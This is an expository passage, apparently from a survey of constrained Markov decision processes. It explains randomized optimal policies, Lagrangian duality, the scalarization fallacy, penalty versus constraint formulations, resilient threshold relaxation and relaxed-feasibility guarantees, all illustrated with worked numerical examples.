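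Denardo and colleagues explain that the corners of the set of all occupancy measures are the deterministic policies. In an ordinary MDP, a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of this set, so a deterministic policy is enough. A limit cuts off part of the set and creates new corners along the cut. In the example, the set is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the limit cuts it at (4, 6), between the two deterministic policies.

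Denardo and colleagues also show that with K limits, some mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. With one limit, an operator could therefore prepare two deterministic policies that differ in only one state and choose one at random at the start of each run.

A stationary policy with one randomized state may randomize every time it returns to that state. In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz prove that there is also an optimal policy that stops randomizing after some step. In the two-action example, such an agent could be careful for the first 8 steps, careful with probability of about 0.71 at the ninth, and fast from then on. This policy randomizes once per run and has V_c = 6 and V_r = 6.4. Always being careful at the ninth step would remove the randomness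 and reduce the reward by less than 0.08. The operators might still reject this policy because all its careful steps come at the beginning.

The results above assume finitely many states or, in Feinberg and Shwartz's case, countably many. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) covers atomless models, in which no single state has positive probability. In these models, deterministic stationary policies achieve everything that randomized ones can. For instance, a machine that measures its temperature with unlimited precision could base its choice on digits far after the decimal point. This rule is formally deterministic, but it works only because those digits are effectively random, so it would hardly satisfy someone who objects to random decisions.

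### Why the starting distribution matters

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained MDP may not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move to the right, which earns a main reward of 1 and an auxiliary reward of −1. An agent on the right can only stay, which earns 1 of each reward. The threshold is 0. To keep the calculation short, the discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

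If at least half of the runs start on the right, the agent can always move from left to right, because the runs that start on the right earn enough auxiliary reward to make up for it. If 75 percent start on the left, the agent can move at most a third of the time. Moving that often earns 0.5 on average, while never moving, the only feasible deterministic policy, earns 0.25. If every run starts on the left, the agent must never move.

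In an ordinary MDP, the agent can pick the best action in each state separately, but with the limit, the best action on the left depends on how many runs start on the right. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives the same reason for models with limited resources. Adding the remaining resources to the state would restore the usual properties, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the number of resources.

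A policy that is optimal for one starting distribution can violate a limit or earn too little reward under another. In Tercan and Ozay's experiment, a motor has to balance a pendulum upright above a pool of water. One auxiliary reward penalizes time under water, and the other penalizes the motor's force. Tercan and Ozay computed an optimal policy for runs that mostly start near the top, one for runs that mostly start at the bottom, and one for a uniform distribution over all states. They tested each policy on 100 random starting distributions and counted how often it met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible reward. The policy for the top succeeded on 33 percent of them, the policy for the bottom on 1 percent, and the policy for the uniform distribution on 51 percent.

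The policy for upright starts usually failed because it broke the limit on average force. A pendulum that starts upright rarely needs much force, so this policy could use a lot of force in other states without raising the average much. When runs began in those other states, the average exceeded the limit. The other two policies were feasible from more starting states, but they were sometimes more cautious than necessary and earned less reward as a result.

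Tercan and Ozay note that a policy can meet the threshold under every starting distribution by depending on the state where the run began. This requires solving a separate problem for each starting state, which is impractical when there are many. Meeting the threshold from each state separately also prevents runs with a surplus from making up for runs that fall short. In the example with left and right, an agent under this requirement would never move, and would earn 0.25 instead of 0.5 when 75 percent of runs start on the left.

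Long-run averages can avoid the problem. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) studies sensors with limits on average use, in a model where the system can get from any state to any other. The early part of a run has no effect on a long-run average, so the best achievable value is the same from every starting state.

### Small changes in a threshold

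Thresholds change too, for instance when a regulator tightens a rule. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, ask when a small adjustment to the old optimal policy gives an optimal policy for the new threshold.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz begin with equality constraints, where each constrained total must equal a given level. Suppose a policy is optimal for certain levels, and its probabilities are then changed without introducing an action it never used in that state. They prove that the changed policy is optimal for the levels equal to its new totals.

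With one constraint, an operator may therefore only have to change one probability to meet a new required level. If the optimal policy randomizes between two actions in one state, changing that probability produces an optimal policy for every level between the lowest and highest totals it can reach. In the two-action example, the probability is p, and it covers all levels from 0 to 10. If the operators raise the requirement from 6 to 7, they change p from 0.6 to 0.7 and the reward falls from 6.4 to 5.8. In larger models, changing the probability may cover only a narrow range of levels, and beyond that range the agent has to change what it does in some other state or use a different action.

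The condition about new actions is necessary. Suppose the machine has a third action with a reward of 0.5 and an auxiliary reward of 0.5. The optimal policy never uses it, because choosing fast or careful with equal probability gives the same auxiliary reward and a higher main reward, 0.7. A policy that chooses careful 60 percent of the time, fast 39 percent and the third action 1 percent is very close to the optimal policy. It has V_c = 6.05 and V_r = 6.35. But the best policy with V_c = 6.05 has V_r = 6.37, so the nearby policy is not optimal for its level of V_c.

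An equality constraint and a minimum can have different optimal policies. If careful steps earned 1 and fast steps 0.4, an agent that had to keep V_c at exactly 6 would earn at most 7.6, while one that needed a V_c of at least 6 could always be careful and earn 10. Zadorojniy and Shwartz therefore extend their result to inequalities. They first show that a limit with room to spare at the optimum can be dropped without affecting optimality. The result then holds for changed policies that introduce no new actions and still respect the limits that had room to spare. The thresholds that were exactly met move to the changed policy's totals, and the others stay the same.

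### Feasible policies and feasible states

In control theory, "feasible set" usually means a set of states. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the states from which at least one policy can keep the system safe at every future step. A state can be safe now and still lie outside this set. For example, a car that travels at 20 meters per second and can brake at 8 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop. If an obstacle is 15 meters ahead, the car has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash.

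Π(b), by contrast, is a set of policies, and membership depends on expected totals from a given starting distribution. Yu and colleagues object to such limits because they average the danger over the whole run, although a collision takes only a single step. If every fast step in the two-action example counted as a violation, the machine's one state would be feasible in their sense, because the agent could always be careful. But the optimal constrained policy would not be safe, because with p = 0.6 the chance of at least one fast step in the first ten is above 99 percent.

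The term "feasible policy" is also ambiguous. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, call a policy feasible if it stays safe forever from at least one state. A driving policy that is safe only when the car starts parked would meet this definition even if every run started on a highway, where the policy could exceed any reasonable limit on expected collisions.

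Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticize papers on safe reinforcement learning for using inconsistent terms for feasibility. One example is a 2021 paper that calls a state feasible if the policy, starting there, keeps cumulative cost within a limit. This definition classifies states, as in control theory, but does so by cumulative cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Yang and colleagues also distinguish between the states from which a particular policy stays safe and those from which some policy could. In their emergency braking experiments, the first set grows as training improves the policy, while the second is determined by the car and the road.

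## Why a threshold differs from a penalty, and what moving it costs

The linear program finds an optimal constrained policy, but most reinforcement learning software is designed for a single reward function. To use such software, one can add a multiple of the auxiliary reward to the main reward, drop the threshold, and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. With the right multiple, this calculation gives the correct value of V*(b), but the resulting policy may not meet the threshold.

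### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The Lagrangian puts the main reward and the threshold into one expression:

L(π, λ) = V_r + λ(V_c − b)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight of at least 0. When λ is positive, the second term raises the Lagrangian if a policy exceeds the threshold and lowers it if the policy falls short. With several limits, the Lagrangian has one such term for each.

For a fixed λ, finding the policy that maximizes L is an ordinary MDP problem, because V_r + λV_c is the policy's value under the single reward r + λc, and the constant λb does not affect which policy is best. In the two-action example, a fast step is then worth 1 and a careful step is worth 0.4 + λ.

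Let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches for a given λ. The optimal constrained policy meets the threshold, so its second term is at least 0 and its L is at least V*(b). D(λ) is therefore never below V*(b), whatever the value of λ. Strong duality says that the lowest of these upper bounds is exact:

min D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 = V*(b)

In the example, L = 10 − 6p + λ(10p − 6). If λ is below 0.6, the best choice is p = 0, which gives D(λ) = 10 − 6λ. If λ is above 0.6, the best choice is p = 1, which gives D(λ) = 4 + 4λ. D(λ) is lowest at λ = 0.6, where both formulas give 6.4, the same value as the linear program.

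Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state this theorem for long-run averages in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and credit it to a 2019 paper by Paternain and others. They find it notable because values are not concave in the action probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a gap between the two sides. However, values are linear in the occupancy measure, so with finitely many states and actions the theorem follows from linear programming duality. The theorem requires at least one feasible policy. With a threshold of 11, which no policy can reach, D(λ) = 4 − λ for every λ above 0.6, so it falls without bound as λ grows.

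### The scalarization fallacy

Since λ = 0.6 gives the correct value, the operators might drop the threshold and reward the agent with r + 0.6c instead. The table shows the results for this weight and nearby ones.

| λ | Fast step | Careful step | Best policy | V_r | V_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | always fast | 10 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 1 | 0.99 | always fast | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | all policies tie | 4 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
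| 0.61 | 1 | 1.01 | always careful | 4 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.1 | always careful | 4 | 10 |

No weight makes p = 0.6 the only optimal choice. With a weight just below 0.6, the agent ignores the requirement. With a weight just above 0.6, it is always careful and earns 2.4 less reward than it could have. At exactly 0.6, the optimal constrained policy and always being fast both maximize the combined reward, so a solver could return either.

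*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding the optimal multiplier λ solves the constrained problem. Fixing λ gives an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem can only be solved with randomness, this deterministic policy ties with the solution at the optimal λ but does not solve the constrained problem. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still pick each move with equal probability too, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own.

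The problem also occurs in models with more than one state. In the example with left and right, where 75 percent of runs start on the left, the best policy moves to the right a third of the time. With a weight of λ, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses this case to show that methods that repeatedly solve the weighted problem may never find the optimal constrained policy.

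Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent monitors two locations, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least a third of its time at each, and as much of the rest as possible at a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the two locations, and from a location it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose instead that a step at the base is worth 1, and steps at R₁ and R₂ are worth λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it stays at R₁ forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy ties.

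Trained agents can also respond abruptly to a penalty's weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a task in which an agent has to reach a goal and is penalized for visiting lava. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1. When they added the weighted penalty directly to the reward, even a weight of 0.01 brought lava visits close to the minimum. This was partly due to the training method. With a second penalty for battery use, the agent responded more gradually when the researchers instead combined separate estimates of how much better or worse than average each action was.

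A fixed weight works in some cases. *ReLOAD* (2023) points out that one reward dominates when a threshold is close to its highest or lowest possible value. With a threshold of 10 in the two-action example, any λ above 0.6 gives the correct policy, which is to always choose the careful action.

A weight can also work in the middle of the range if a deterministic policy meets the threshold exactly. Suppose the machine has a third action, moderate, with a reward of 0.8 and an auxiliary reward of 0.5. For every λ between 0.4 and 0.8, the best policy is to choose moderate at every step, which gives V_c = 5. A designer with a threshold of 5 could use any of these weights. With a threshold of 6, the agent would have to mix moderate and careful steps, and no fixed weight would make the right mixture better than all others.

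### Penalizing only the shortfall

A bonus of λc rewards every careful step, including those beyond the requirement. The operators could instead charge only for the amount by which V_c falls short:

V_r − w × max(0, 6 − V_c)

For p below 0.6, the penalized reward equals 10 − 6w + (10w − 6)p, which rises with p if w is above 0.6. For p above 0.6, the charge is zero and the reward falls as p rises. Any w above 0.6 therefore makes p = 0.6 the best choice. In optimization this is called an exact penalty, and it works once the weight exceeds the optimal multiplier, which economists call the shadow price.

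However, this charge depends on the expected total, so the operators cannot apply it one step at a time. If they charged w for each unit by which a single step fell short of 0.6, a fast step would be worth 1 − 0.6w and a careful step 0.4. The agent would again switch from always fast to always careful, this time at w = 1.

Exact penalties are easier to use when the requirement applies to every step. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) tested an exact penalty on controllers for heating and cooling buildings. Each controller used a model to predict the next temperature in each zone and was designed to keep it within a comfort range with low energy costs and carbon emissions. The paper compared a strict requirement to stay in that range with penalties of different sizes for leaving it.

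On 30 training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 matched the strict requirement to within 0.2 percent. With a weight of 3,000, the controller saved about 3 percent on energy and carbon but lost more than six times as much comfort. On 48 new buildings, the weight of 10,000 scored 3.9 percent worse overall than the strict requirement, because comfort had a higher shadow price in some of them. A weight of 100,000 matched the strict requirement on both sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that a penalty is safe on unfamiliar buildings only if its weight is well above every shadow price, in which case it has the same effect as the constraint.

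Chen and colleagues also point out that the penalty is better when people value comfort at less than it costs to provide, because meeting the requirement exactly is then a waste. When they scored the same runs with a much lower value for comfort, the best penalty beat the strict requirement by up to 28 percent.

### Adapting the weight

Supporters of penalties can reply that λ need not be fixed. A training program can raise λ when the agent falls short of the threshold and lower it when the agent exceeds it. In the two-action example, λ then oscillates around 0.6, and the agent alternates between fast and careful periods. λ will drift unless the agent averages about three careful steps for every two fast ones.

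Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets every limit in the long run if some policy is strictly feasible and the estimates of V_c are unbiased. The average reward per step is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for changing λ and B is the largest possible gap between a step's auxiliary reward and the required average. In the example B is 0.6, so with η = 0.1 the average reward is at most 0.018 per step below the optimum of 0.64.

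The guarantee covers the sequence of actions, not any one policy. If the operators stop the procedure and keep the latest policy, they may get one that is always fast. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating λ after training and treat it as part of the state, where it records how far the agent has fallen behind. They tested this on a larger monitoring task that required the agent to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

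Adding this memory of past performance to the state can also make a single reward enough. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a class of problems that includes CMDPs cannot be expressed with a fixed reward that depends only on the current state and action. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) gets around this restriction by adding such a record to the state. It uses a bounded reward, whereas an earlier method gave an infinite penalty as soon as the record showed a violation.

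Adapting λ has produced mixed results in experiments. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average torque, the turning force of their motors, below 25 percent. The table shows torque and reward with no penalty, a fixed weight of 0.1 and an adapted weight.

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | Adapted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
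| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The fixed weight was too weak for the swimmer and the humanoid, and so strong for the half-cheetah that the robot earned no reward. The adapted weight avoided both extremes but left three of the six robots slightly above the limit. It also did badly on the walker, which earned almost six times as much reward without any penalty and still met the limit. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this exception. Training is also noisy, since the humanoid earned almost twice as much with a torque penalty, which should not raise the best attainable reward.

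Chen and colleagues also trained building controllers by reinforcement learning. After 3 million steps, the controllers with an adapted weight had the lowest overall loss, about 40 percent below those with a fixed penalty. The fixed weight was about four times the shadow price, which in theory was high enough, but those controllers never learned to keep the buildings comfortable. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single reward shared by all zones made it hard to learn which zone was at fault. Even with an adapted weight, the loss of comfort was about five times the training target. These results come from only two runs per method.

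### How the best reward depends on the threshold

The optimal multiplier also tells a designer how much reward a threshold costs. To see why, consider how V*(b) changes with b.

V*(b) never rises as b rises, because a higher threshold can only remove policies from the feasible set. In the two-action example,

V*(b) = 10 − 0.6b

for thresholds from 0 to 10. Lowering b from 6 to 5.5 raises the best reward from 6.4 to 6.7. The gain of 0.3 is the reduction of 0.5 times the multiplier of 0.6.

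Ding and colleagues prove that V*(b) is also concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never lies above the graph. The proof uses a mixture policy, such as one that follows an optimal policy for a threshold of 4 in half of the runs and an optimal policy for a threshold of 8 in the rest. The mixture has a V_c of at least 6, so the best policy for a threshold of 6 must earn at least as much reward as the mixture, which earns the average of V*(4) and V*(8). The same argument works for any two thresholds and any mixing probability, and for several limits at once.

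Because V*(b) is concave, each further unit of safety lowers it by at least as much as the one before. The graph is a straight line in the two-action example, but adding the moderate action bends it. V*(b) then falls from 10 to 8 as b rises from 0 to 5, and from 8 to 4 as b rises from 5 to 10, so each unit of careful work lowers it by 0.4 in the lower half of the range and 0.8 in the upper half. Designers who know only how much their last increase in b lowered V*(b) can therefore infer that the next increase of the same size will lower it by at least as much.

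The optimal multiplier is the steepness of this graph at the chosen threshold. At a bend, such as b = 5 with the moderate action, any number between the slopes on either side is an optimal multiplier. This is why every weight between 0.4 and 0.8 gave the same policy there.

### Little room can mean a high price

Concavity also limits how large the multiplier can be. The Slater constant ζ is the distance from b to the highest attainable V_c. If the threshold rose by all of ζ, the best reward would fall by at least λζ, since the graph only gets steeper. With rewards between 0 and 1, V* lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so it cannot fall by more than 1/(1 − γ). This gives

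λ ≤ (V*(b) − V*(b + ζ)) / ζ ≤ 1 / (ζ(1 − γ)).

In the two-action example with b = 6, ζ is 4. The simple bound on the right is 10/4 = 2.5, while the sharper one in the middle is (6.4 − 4)/4 = 0.6, which equals the multiplier. With b = 9, the simple bound rises to 10, but the multiplier is still 0.6. A small ζ therefore allows a large multiplier but doesn't guarantee one.

The multiplier is indeed large for a machine that can either work behind a guard, with a reward of 1 and an auxiliary reward of 0.9, or stand idle, with a reward of 0 and an auxiliary reward of 1. V_c is always between 9 and 10. With a threshold of 9.5, the machine has to stand idle half the time and earns 5. Lowering the threshold to 9.4 raises the reward to 6, so the multiplier is 10. The simple bound is 20, because ζ is 0.5.

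If ζ is zero, the bound gives no information. With a threshold of 10 in the two-action example, every λ of at least 0.6 is an optimal multiplier. This is a problem for learning algorithms that search for λ within a fixed range, and is one reason their guarantees usually assume a strictly feasible policy.

Like the Slater constant, the multiplier depends on the scale of the auxiliary reward. Halving both that reward and the threshold would double λ to 1.2, so a large multiplier does not show that a limit greatly reduces the main reward unless the scale is known.

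### Choosing the threshold with a cost function

Ding and colleagues use these prices to choose the threshold itself. Their method, resilient constrained reinforcement learning, is for designers who have a provisional threshold but do not know whether any policy can meet it. The agent may change the threshold from b to b + ξ, where a negative ξ relaxes it, and pays a cost h(ξ) for doing so. The problem becomes

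maximize V_r − h(ξ) over policies π and changes ξ, subject to V_c ≥ b + ξ.

The cost h(ξ) is 0 when ξ = 0 and rises increasingly fast as the threshold moves down. The best ξ is where relaxing the threshold slightly more would add as much cost as reward, so that h′(ξ) + λ = 0, where λ is the multiplier at the new threshold. Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium. Their formal definition describes h as concave, but this appears to be a slip, since they call it convex in the surrounding text and rely on convexity in their proofs. If h were concave, each further relaxation would add less cost than the last, and the same equation could identify the worst ξ instead of the best.

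Suppose the operators of the two-action machine set h(ξ) = 0.6ξ². The agent then maximizes

10 − 0.6(6 + ξ) − 0.6ξ² = 6.4 − 0.6ξ − 0.6ξ².

The maximum is at ξ = −0.5. The threshold falls to 5.5, the reward rises from 6.4 to 6.7, and the agent pays a cost of 0.15, for a net gain of 0.15. The result depends heavily on the size of the cost. With h(ξ) = αξ², it is:

| α | ξ | New threshold | V_r |
|---|---|---|---|
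| 0.03 | −6 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 5.7 | 6.58 |
| 6 | −0.05 | 5.95 | 6.43 |

With α = 0.03 the limit disappears. Even a very high α leaves some relaxation, because the first small step away from ξ = 0 adds almost nothing to the cost. A quadratic cost therefore weakens every limit that reduces the agent's reward, including limits the agent could have met. A cost of w per unit of relaxation is instead the same as the penalty on the shortfall. The threshold stays at 6 if w is above 0.6 and drops to 0 if w is below 0.6.

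The idea came from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it to forecasting, with limits on prediction errors. Designers often can't tell in advance which limits a model can meet, so the method relaxes them until the gain in overall accuracy no longer justifies loosening them further.

Ding and colleagues tested their method in three simulations, all with a discount factor of 0.9 and costs of the form αξ², summed over the limits:

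- In a random model with 20 states and 5 actions, the highest attainable auxiliary value was about 5.56 and the threshold was 8. The method had to relax the threshold by at least 2.44, and it relaxed it less as α increased.
- In a version of the monitoring problem with three locations, the thresholds were 7 and 9. A step at the second location counted 1.2, so meeting both would have taken a discounted total of 7 + 7.5 = 14.5 steps out of 10. The method relaxed one threshold more than the other.
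- On a ten-by-ten grid with the same thresholds, a robot had to monitor three areas. An algorithm without relaxation produced a policy that ignored the area with the main reward. The resilient version covered all three areas and earned more of the main reward.

The simpler of two learning algorithms oscillated when α was small, while a version that predicts the next update converged. In the random model, this version came close to the solution that Ding and colleagues had computed separately.

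All three simulations started from thresholds that no policy could meet, so they do not show how much the method would relax a threshold that was already feasible. The models were also small, and Ding and colleagues leave sample-based algorithms to future work.

### Whether a safety limit should have a price

Critics can object that a safety limit should not depend on how much reward the agent gains by relaxing it. In the two-action example, the agent is careful 55 percent of the time instead of 60 percent because going fast earns a high reward, although it could easily have met the original limit. If a careful step earned only 0.1 instead of 0.4, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the same cost function would lower the threshold to 5.25. The limit weakens as the unsafe action's reward advantage grows, which is hard to defend when the limit comes from a law or a contract.

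A cost function also brings back much the same balancing problem that constraints were meant to remove, because someone has to choose α. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues that designers struggle to balance rewards against penalties. A penalty that is too large can stop the agent from exploring, and one that is too small can have dangerous consequences. The paper recommends constraints as a more natural way to express safety requirements.

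The best reply applies to limits that may be impossible to meet. If the operators ask for a V_c of 11, an algorithm that strictly enforces the threshold has no solution, and an adapted λ keeps growing. Some limit has to be relaxed, and a cost function lets the operators decide in advance how. With h(ξ) = 0.6ξ², the threshold falls from 11 to 10, so the agent is always careful. This is the smallest relaxation that makes the problem feasible.

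That reply justifies relaxing a limit only until some policy can meet it. With h(ξ) = 0.2ξ², the threshold would fall to 9.5, and the last 0.5 of that drop would again give up safety for reward. Chen and colleagues' strict controller avoids this. When no action can keep a building within its comfort range, for example while it is warming up, the controller first minimizes the violation and only then takes cost into account.

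With several conflicting limits, the smallest relaxation may not be unique. The conflicting thresholds of the operators and the sales department, 6 and 5, must be lowered by a total of 1, and any split of that total makes them feasible. Even with the same cost of 0.6ξ² for each threshold, the agent would lower the careful threshold by 0.75 and the fast one by only 0.25, because fast steps earn more reward. To keep the main reward out of this decision, the operators can first choose the feasible relaxation with the lowest total cost, which is 0.5 for each threshold, and then find the policy with the highest reward under the new thresholds.

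## What a relaxed feasible set is

A relaxed feasible set contains every policy that meets each threshold or falls short of it by no more than a stated tolerance. The thresholds do not change, unlike in resilient constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent replaces a threshold with a lower one.

### Definition and nesting

Each limit has its own tolerance τ_i, which is at least 0. The relaxed feasible set is

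Π(b − τ) = { π in Π : V_i ≥ b_i − τ_i for every i }.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the cost form, with a separate limit d_i on each cost. In this form, the relaxed set replaces each limit d_i with d_i + τ_i.

In the two-action example, a tolerance of 0.5 lowers the minimum for V_c from 6 to 5.5, so the relaxed set contains every p from 0.55 to 1. Suppose the sales department also requires the discounted total of fast steps to be at least 2, which rules out any p above 0.8. If this requirement comes from a contract, the operators can give it a tolerance of 0 and keep the tolerance of 0.5 for careful work. The relaxed set then runs from 0.55 to 0.8.

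Many papers use a single tolerance for all limits. For example, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) allows a shortfall of ε on every threshold. This makes sense if a shortfall of a given size is equally serious for every limit, which is unlikely when one limit applies to the number of orders and another to the number of accidents.

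Tightening the thresholds shrinks the feasible set and relaxing them enlarges it. For any margins Δ_i and tolerances τ_i of at least 0,

Π(b + Δ) ⊆ Π(b) ⊆ Π(b − τ).

To prove this, take any policy in Π(b + Δ). It has V_i ≥ b_i + Δ_i ≥ b_i for every i, so it belongs to Π(b). Any policy in Π(b) has V_i ≥ b_i ≥ b_i − τ_i for every i, so it belongs to Π(b − τ).

With Δ = τ = 0.5 and only the limit on careful work, the three sets start at p = 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55. The best reward rises from 6.1 to 6.4 to 6.7.

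The nesting can fail if one threshold goes down while another goes up. With minimums of 6 for careful steps and 2 for fast ones, p can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. With minimums of 5.5 and 3, it can be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.7, so neither set contains the other.

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, use the same nesting when the agent does not know the thresholds, as when a self-driving car enters a country with different traffic laws. The agent estimates each threshold from observations and calculates a bound on the error. If the estimate is 6.1 and the error is at most 0.3, the pessimistic threshold is 6.4 and the optimistic one is 5.8. The true feasible set then contains the pessimistic set and lies within the optimistic one, so any policy that reaches 6.4 meets the true threshold. Zuo and He prove that this nesting holds with high probability, whereas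 it is certain when the thresholds are known.

### The relaxed and strict guarantees

A policy can belong to the relaxed feasible set and still earn little. Always being careful has a V_c of 10 but earns only 4. Researchers therefore combine the condition on the limits with one on the main reward:

| | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | V_r ≥ V*(b) − ε | V_r ≥ V*(b) − ε |
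| Each auxiliary reward | V_i ≥ b_i − τ_i | V_i ≥ b_i |

With ε = τ = 0.5, a policy in the example must earn at least 5.9, so p can be at most about 0.683. Relaxed feasibility then allows any p from 0.55 to 0.683, and strict feasibility allows any p from 0.6 to 0.683.

Vaswani and colleagues set τ equal to ε but mention that the two can differ. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep τ and ε separate, in a model where the expected future cost must stay within a limit after every possible history. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use the cost form, where relaxed feasibility means a cost of at most b + ε and strict feasibility means a cost of at most b.

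Even for strict feasibility, a learning algorithm can usually give a guarantee only with high probability, because the data may be misleading. The guarantee may also apply to a mixture policy, as in the work of Vaswani and colleagues and in Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*. The mixture then meets the threshold on average, but some of the policies in it may not.

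### Why a relaxed answer can earn more than the optimum

Both guarantees compare the reward with V*(b), the best reward under the original thresholds, not V*(b − τ). The policy p = 0.55 satisfies the relaxed guarantee with τ = 0.5 and earns 6.7, while the optimal constrained policy π* earns 6.4. "Within ε of the optimum" therefore means no more than ε below it. Under the relaxed guarantee, the reward can be higher than the optimum because the returned policy only has to meet the thresholds b − τ, while π* has to meet b.

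This gives a simple check on published results. If a policy earns more than V*(b), it must violate at least one threshold.

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, prove a result of this kind for problems where the true transition probabilities may differ from a simulator's. They minimize a main cost J₀, which lies between 0 and H = 1/(1 − γ), subject to limits on other costs. To do this, they look for the policy that minimizes the larger of J₀/λ and the worst violation of any limit, where λ = 2H/ε. The optimal constrained policy violates no limit, so its larger number is J₀/λ, which is at most ε/2. Neither number for the minimizing policy can exceed this value of J₀/λ, so its main cost is no higher than that of the optimal constrained policy, and it violates no limit by more than ε.

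With a single limit b, a policy that falls short of the limit by s earns at most V*(b) + λs, where V*(b) is the optimal reward under the limit and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. This bound holds because V* is concave in b.

*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses the same fact to bound a violation. Suppose an algorithm can show that

V*(b) − V_r + C × shortfall ≤ β

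for some weight C larger than λ. A high reward could make the left side small even if the shortfall were large, but the reward can exceed V*(b) by at most λ × shortfall. It follows that the shortfall is at most β/(C − λ). For p = 0.55 and C = 2, the left side is 6.4 − 6.7 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the bound is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, which is the exact shortfall.

### Three meanings of relaxing

People use the word "relaxing" for three different decisions, which are easy to confuse because all of them subtract something from b:

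- The operators can change the stated limit from 6 to 5.5. A policy with V_c = 5.5 then meets the requirement in full, and the reward to compare it with is V*(5.5) = 6.7.
- They can keep the limit at 6 but give the solver a looser working threshold, written b′.
- They can accept an answer that falls short of 6 by up to τ, whatever threshold the solver used. The reward to compare it with is still V*(6) = 6.4.

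Vaswani and colleagues combine a looser working threshold with an accepted shortfall. For an allowed shortfall of ε, they set the working threshold to b′ = b − 3ε/8. With b = 6 and ε = 0.5, b′ is 5.8125. Their solver uses an estimated model and may end up ε/4, or 0.125, below b′. The true V_c may be lower than the estimate by another 3ε/8, or 0.1875. In the worst case, the policy's true V_c is 5.8125 − 0.125 − 0.1875 = 5.5, which is the full ε below b.

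Estimation errors can cause a shortfall, but they can also make good policies look infeasible, so the solver uses a looser threshold. If the estimated V_c of π* is 5.9 instead of 6, a solver with a threshold of 6 will reject π* and may choose a policy with lower reward. A threshold of 5.8125 keeps π* available. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) similarly sets b′ = b − ε/4 for long-run averages. Its tolerance also has to cover the error from solving a discounted problem instead of the original one.

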